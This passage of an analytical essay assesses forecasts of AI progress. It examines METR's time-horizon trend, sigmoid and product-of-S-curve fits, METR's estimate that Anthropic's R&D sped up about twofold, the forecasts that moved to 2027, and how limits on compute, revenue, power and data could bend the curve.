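horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants and the base and reasoning terms each follow an S-curve over time. The reasoning term is zero for models without that training. The terms multiply because reasoning needs a good base model to work with, and it makes a good base model more useful. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

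Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about such products when the components follow identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, every component grows almost exponentially. The product does too, but faster than any one component, because its growth rate is the sum of theirs. The components then level off one by one, and after the last inflection point the product is nearly flat. With three components, the product's growth rate starts at three times a single component's initial rate, then falls to about two, one and finally zero times that rate.

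The theorem shows how a long exponential-looking trend could end with no sign of this in its early part. But under its assumptions the growth rate can only fall, because each component's growth rate is the fraction of its ceiling that remains. In METR's data, the growth rate rises after 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that rise only because its reasoning term switches on when reasoning models appear, and the theorem has no term that starts partway through.

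### Why the comparison of errors is weak

The paper compares five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between fitted and measured horizons.

| Curve | Target of the fit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | Success on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
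| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | Success on individual tasks | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid appears to fit twelve times better than METR's exponential, but it is the only curve in the table chosen to make the error in raw minutes small. That error depends mostly on the latest models. METR minimised errors in the logarithms instead, which gives every model equal weight.

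The last row shows how much the choice of target matters. The product of two exponentials has an error more than eight times as large as that of METR's single exponential, even though it includes the single exponential as a special case, since γ₂ can be close to zero. If both curves had had the same target, the more flexible one could hardly have had the larger error.

All five curves were also judged on the data used to fit them. With only 15 AI models, there was little data to hold back, but fitting the curves to models released before 2025 and then predicting the 2025 models would have been a more useful test. The estimated inflection point fell within six months of the last data point, which is typical of logistic fits to early data.

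Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair, note that their models have more constants than METR's, and say that the multiplication of base and reasoning still needs testing. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and wanted to show that forecasts of it are fragile rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They succeed, because METR's sigmoid had its inflection far in the future and theirs had it in the past, which is good evidence that the data did not determine a ceiling.

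### The models that followed

GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point, and in January 2026 METR estimated its time horizon at 214 minutes. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, so the single sigmoid's ceiling was below about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more.

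These estimates are very uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from about 0.4 to 4.2 times the central estimate. The same proportions would put Opus 4.6 between 4.5 and 51 hours, so this measurement alone can't rule out a seven-hour ceiling. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and errors in the few long tasks affect the estimates for every strong model at once. Still, both central estimates are well above the ceiling and show no sign that growth was levelling off, so the single sigmoid has very probably failed.

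METR's original exponential was also too low. A horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025 that doubled every seven months would have reached about three hours a year later, a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.6. Ge and colleagues' two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar projections until about July 2026, when the two-part model was due to flatten. Actual horizons had passed both projections by then. The data therefore count against the plateau, but they also don't support the seven-month doubling time it was meant to replace.

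The condition attached to the two-part forecast is harder to test. Ge and colleagues expect a plateau unless another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrives. If progress continues, someone can always call a new technique that breakthrough. To make the forecast testable, Ge and colleagues would have to say beforehand what counts as one.

### A forecast from counts of systems and papers

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe AI history as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of research. Their main data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They chose this kind of curve partly because AI research has had three booms and two slumps, which a single exponential can't reproduce. In their fit, the current wave grows fastest around 2024, and deep learning declines around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental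 innovation emerges. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

They checked the result against the number of AI papers posted each year from 2008 to 2023, and against data on graphics chips and internet users. In a separate comparison, a logistic curve also fitted the cumulative number of papers mentioning "large language model" better than an exponential did. But these figures measure activity, and the number of papers or systems can level off while the best systems keep improving. If companies spent the same money on a few very large models instead of many small ones, the number of systems would grow more slowly even if ability kept improving as fast as before.

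Later measurements of capability therefore can't directly refute the forecast, but they show that it is a poor guide to capability. The best scores on Epoch's index have risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, with no sign of slowing after the point when growth was supposedly fastest. That point fell close to the end of the data, as did the inflection point that Ge and colleagues fitted.

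The exception for fundamental innovation raises the same difficulty as Ge and colleagues' exception for breakthroughs, and the two groups would apply their exceptions differently. Jin and colleagues regard even large language models as extensions of existing deep learning, whereas Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology with its own S-curve. Depending on which view is right, the current wave either has yet to finish or has already been replaced by a new one.

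### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they could look for faster-than-exponential progress from inside the company. They had access to scores of unreleased models, data on computing power and staff numbers, and surveys of employees, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR accepts no payment for such work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

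METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR combined this with other evidence to estimate a twofold acceleration (range 1.3 to 3). The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

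Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty in one analysis, so it understates the overall uncertainty.

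METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to AI, a figure based on judgement rather than measurement, and says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index covers easily checked tasks and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated it, if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

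Employees gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers little weight. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised a similar Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A twelvefold gain would also be hard to reconcile with a company that progresses only twice as fast, unless computing power or some other part of research limited its progress.

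Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company withheld details of what drives the speed-up because they are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. His reason for the redactions is plausible, but because of them the public has to trust METR's judgement, and METR's own team disagreed about how to interpret the data.

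The figure of two matters partly because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the full report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that models from July had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

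### Forecasts that moved to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI has now made progress 1.7 times as fast. This roughly matches AI accounting for 80% of a doubling of the pace on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. On the same assumption, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would give an AI effect of 1.2 to 2.4. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had not expected such a large effect. Its model, with the settings of its most bullish member, had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 a chance below 4%.

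The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This means AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even its most bullish member had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The new forecast combines several methods:

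| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of AI research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extension of self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extension of Anthropic's own automation ratings | Late 2027 |
| Rising research gains per index point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

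The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because they rely largely on METR's estimate, staff reports of productivity gains and Anthropic's ratings of its own work. The last method keeps only the small minority of simulated histories that match the new figure, and these may be unusual in other ways that also bring the date forward. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, this filtering won't correct it. Lifland and colleagues are still investigating why the model failed, and warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made errors.

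Cotra's headline result, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, depends on the stronger assumption that the acceleration compounds, with faster AI continually speeding up research. METR's twofold estimate doesn't establish that the acceleration compounds. A rate that has doubled once is also compatible with two exponentials in succession, just as world output could have accelerated once around the industrial revolution.

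### What else could have bent the line

A comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a different cause. The frontier of Epoch's index became about twice as steep in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning. Anthropic showed no such break in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. The frontier has not sped up twice, by a total factor of four, as it should have if AI had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one.

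This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, and METR thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is less convincing for October 2026, because METR saw internal evidence that AI's contribution was growing. If Anthropic stays in the lead and keeps its new pace, Epoch's index should soon rise clearly faster than 15 points a year. If the pace falls back, a one-off gain from reasoning becomes more likely.

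Part of the steepening could also be a single jump. dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a large jump at Claude Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits quite well. A jump raises the level only once, so a forecast that treats it as a lasting increase in slope will soon be too high. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a jump and no change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. METR identifies three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. They make some acceleration after Mythos likely, but three closely spaced models from one company aren't enough to determine how large it is.

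Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real research inside OpenAI has lagged behind measures like these. Progress can be fast on well-specified tasks and slow on messy ones. If so, a forecast of a superhuman researcher needs evidence about messy tasks, which METR's main estimate doesn't cover.

### What limits on inputs would do to the curve

Growth could also slow if the resources behind it grow more slowly. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would block progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

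Genewein and colleagues put growth in effective computing power at tenfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues put growth in algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate for physical computing power of about 3.3-fold growth a year. Doubling computing power should add 4.5 index points, the same as doubling efficiency. In the last column, the horizon doubles with every five points.

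| Computing power per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Index points per year | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 15 | 4 months |
| 1.8-fold | 3-fold | 11 | 5.4 months |
| No growth | 3-fold | 7 | 8.4 months |
| 3.3-fold | No growth | 8 | 7.7 months |
| No growth | No growth | 0 | never doubles |

The first row matches the pace of Epoch's frontier since 2024, which lends the calculation some support. If computing power stopped growing, the index would rise about half as fast and the time horizon would still grow exponentially. In practice, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power for experiments, though AI assistance could offset some of that slowdown. A plateau would require computing power and algorithms both to stop improving, or a limit that neither can overcome.

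Money determines how long computing power can keep growing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. More revenue pays for more chips, but no company's revenue can exceed what the world economy can pay. An industry that earned a thousandth of world output would reach all of it in 3.3 years at eightfold annual growth, or in about six years at the 2024 rate. Revenue growth must slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. The slowdown would appear on a logarithmic chart of the time horizon as a gradual bend towards a lower slope, not a ceiling.

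A shortage of electricity would act more abruptly. If new data centres had to wait for power stations or grid connections, computing power could level off for a year or two and then jump once the power arrived. Progress in AI capabilities would slow and then recover. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve during the slowdown would find a convincing ceiling, as someone could have done with hominid brain size during its long plateau.

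Companies at first used only a small part of their computing power to train models for reasoning, so they could increase that part much faster than the total. Once it makes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total. Some of the acceleration since 2024 may therefore be temporary, even without a chip shortage.

A shortage of training data could limit AI progress, but probably not for every skill at once. AI systems can practise on programming or mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers. Much less training data exists for work whose quality depends on human judgement or becomes clear only after years. A shortage there would flatten progress on that work while scores on easily checked tasks kept rising. An index made up mostly of checkable tasks would barely show the slowdown.

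A deliberate slowdown is the hardest limit to forecast because it depends on people's decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow improvements in capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A pause in training would flatten the curve while it lasted. If companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms during the pause, capabilities could rise quickly afterwards and make up much of the delay. A lasting limit on the size of training runs would leave algorithms as the main source of growth, similar to the scenario in the third row of the table.

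If companies keep their best models internal for longer, a chart of public models could flatten while the models in use inside the companies improve as fast as before. To the public, this would look the same as a pause in progress. Anthropic estimated its own acceleration at 1.7, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added the newest unreleased models.
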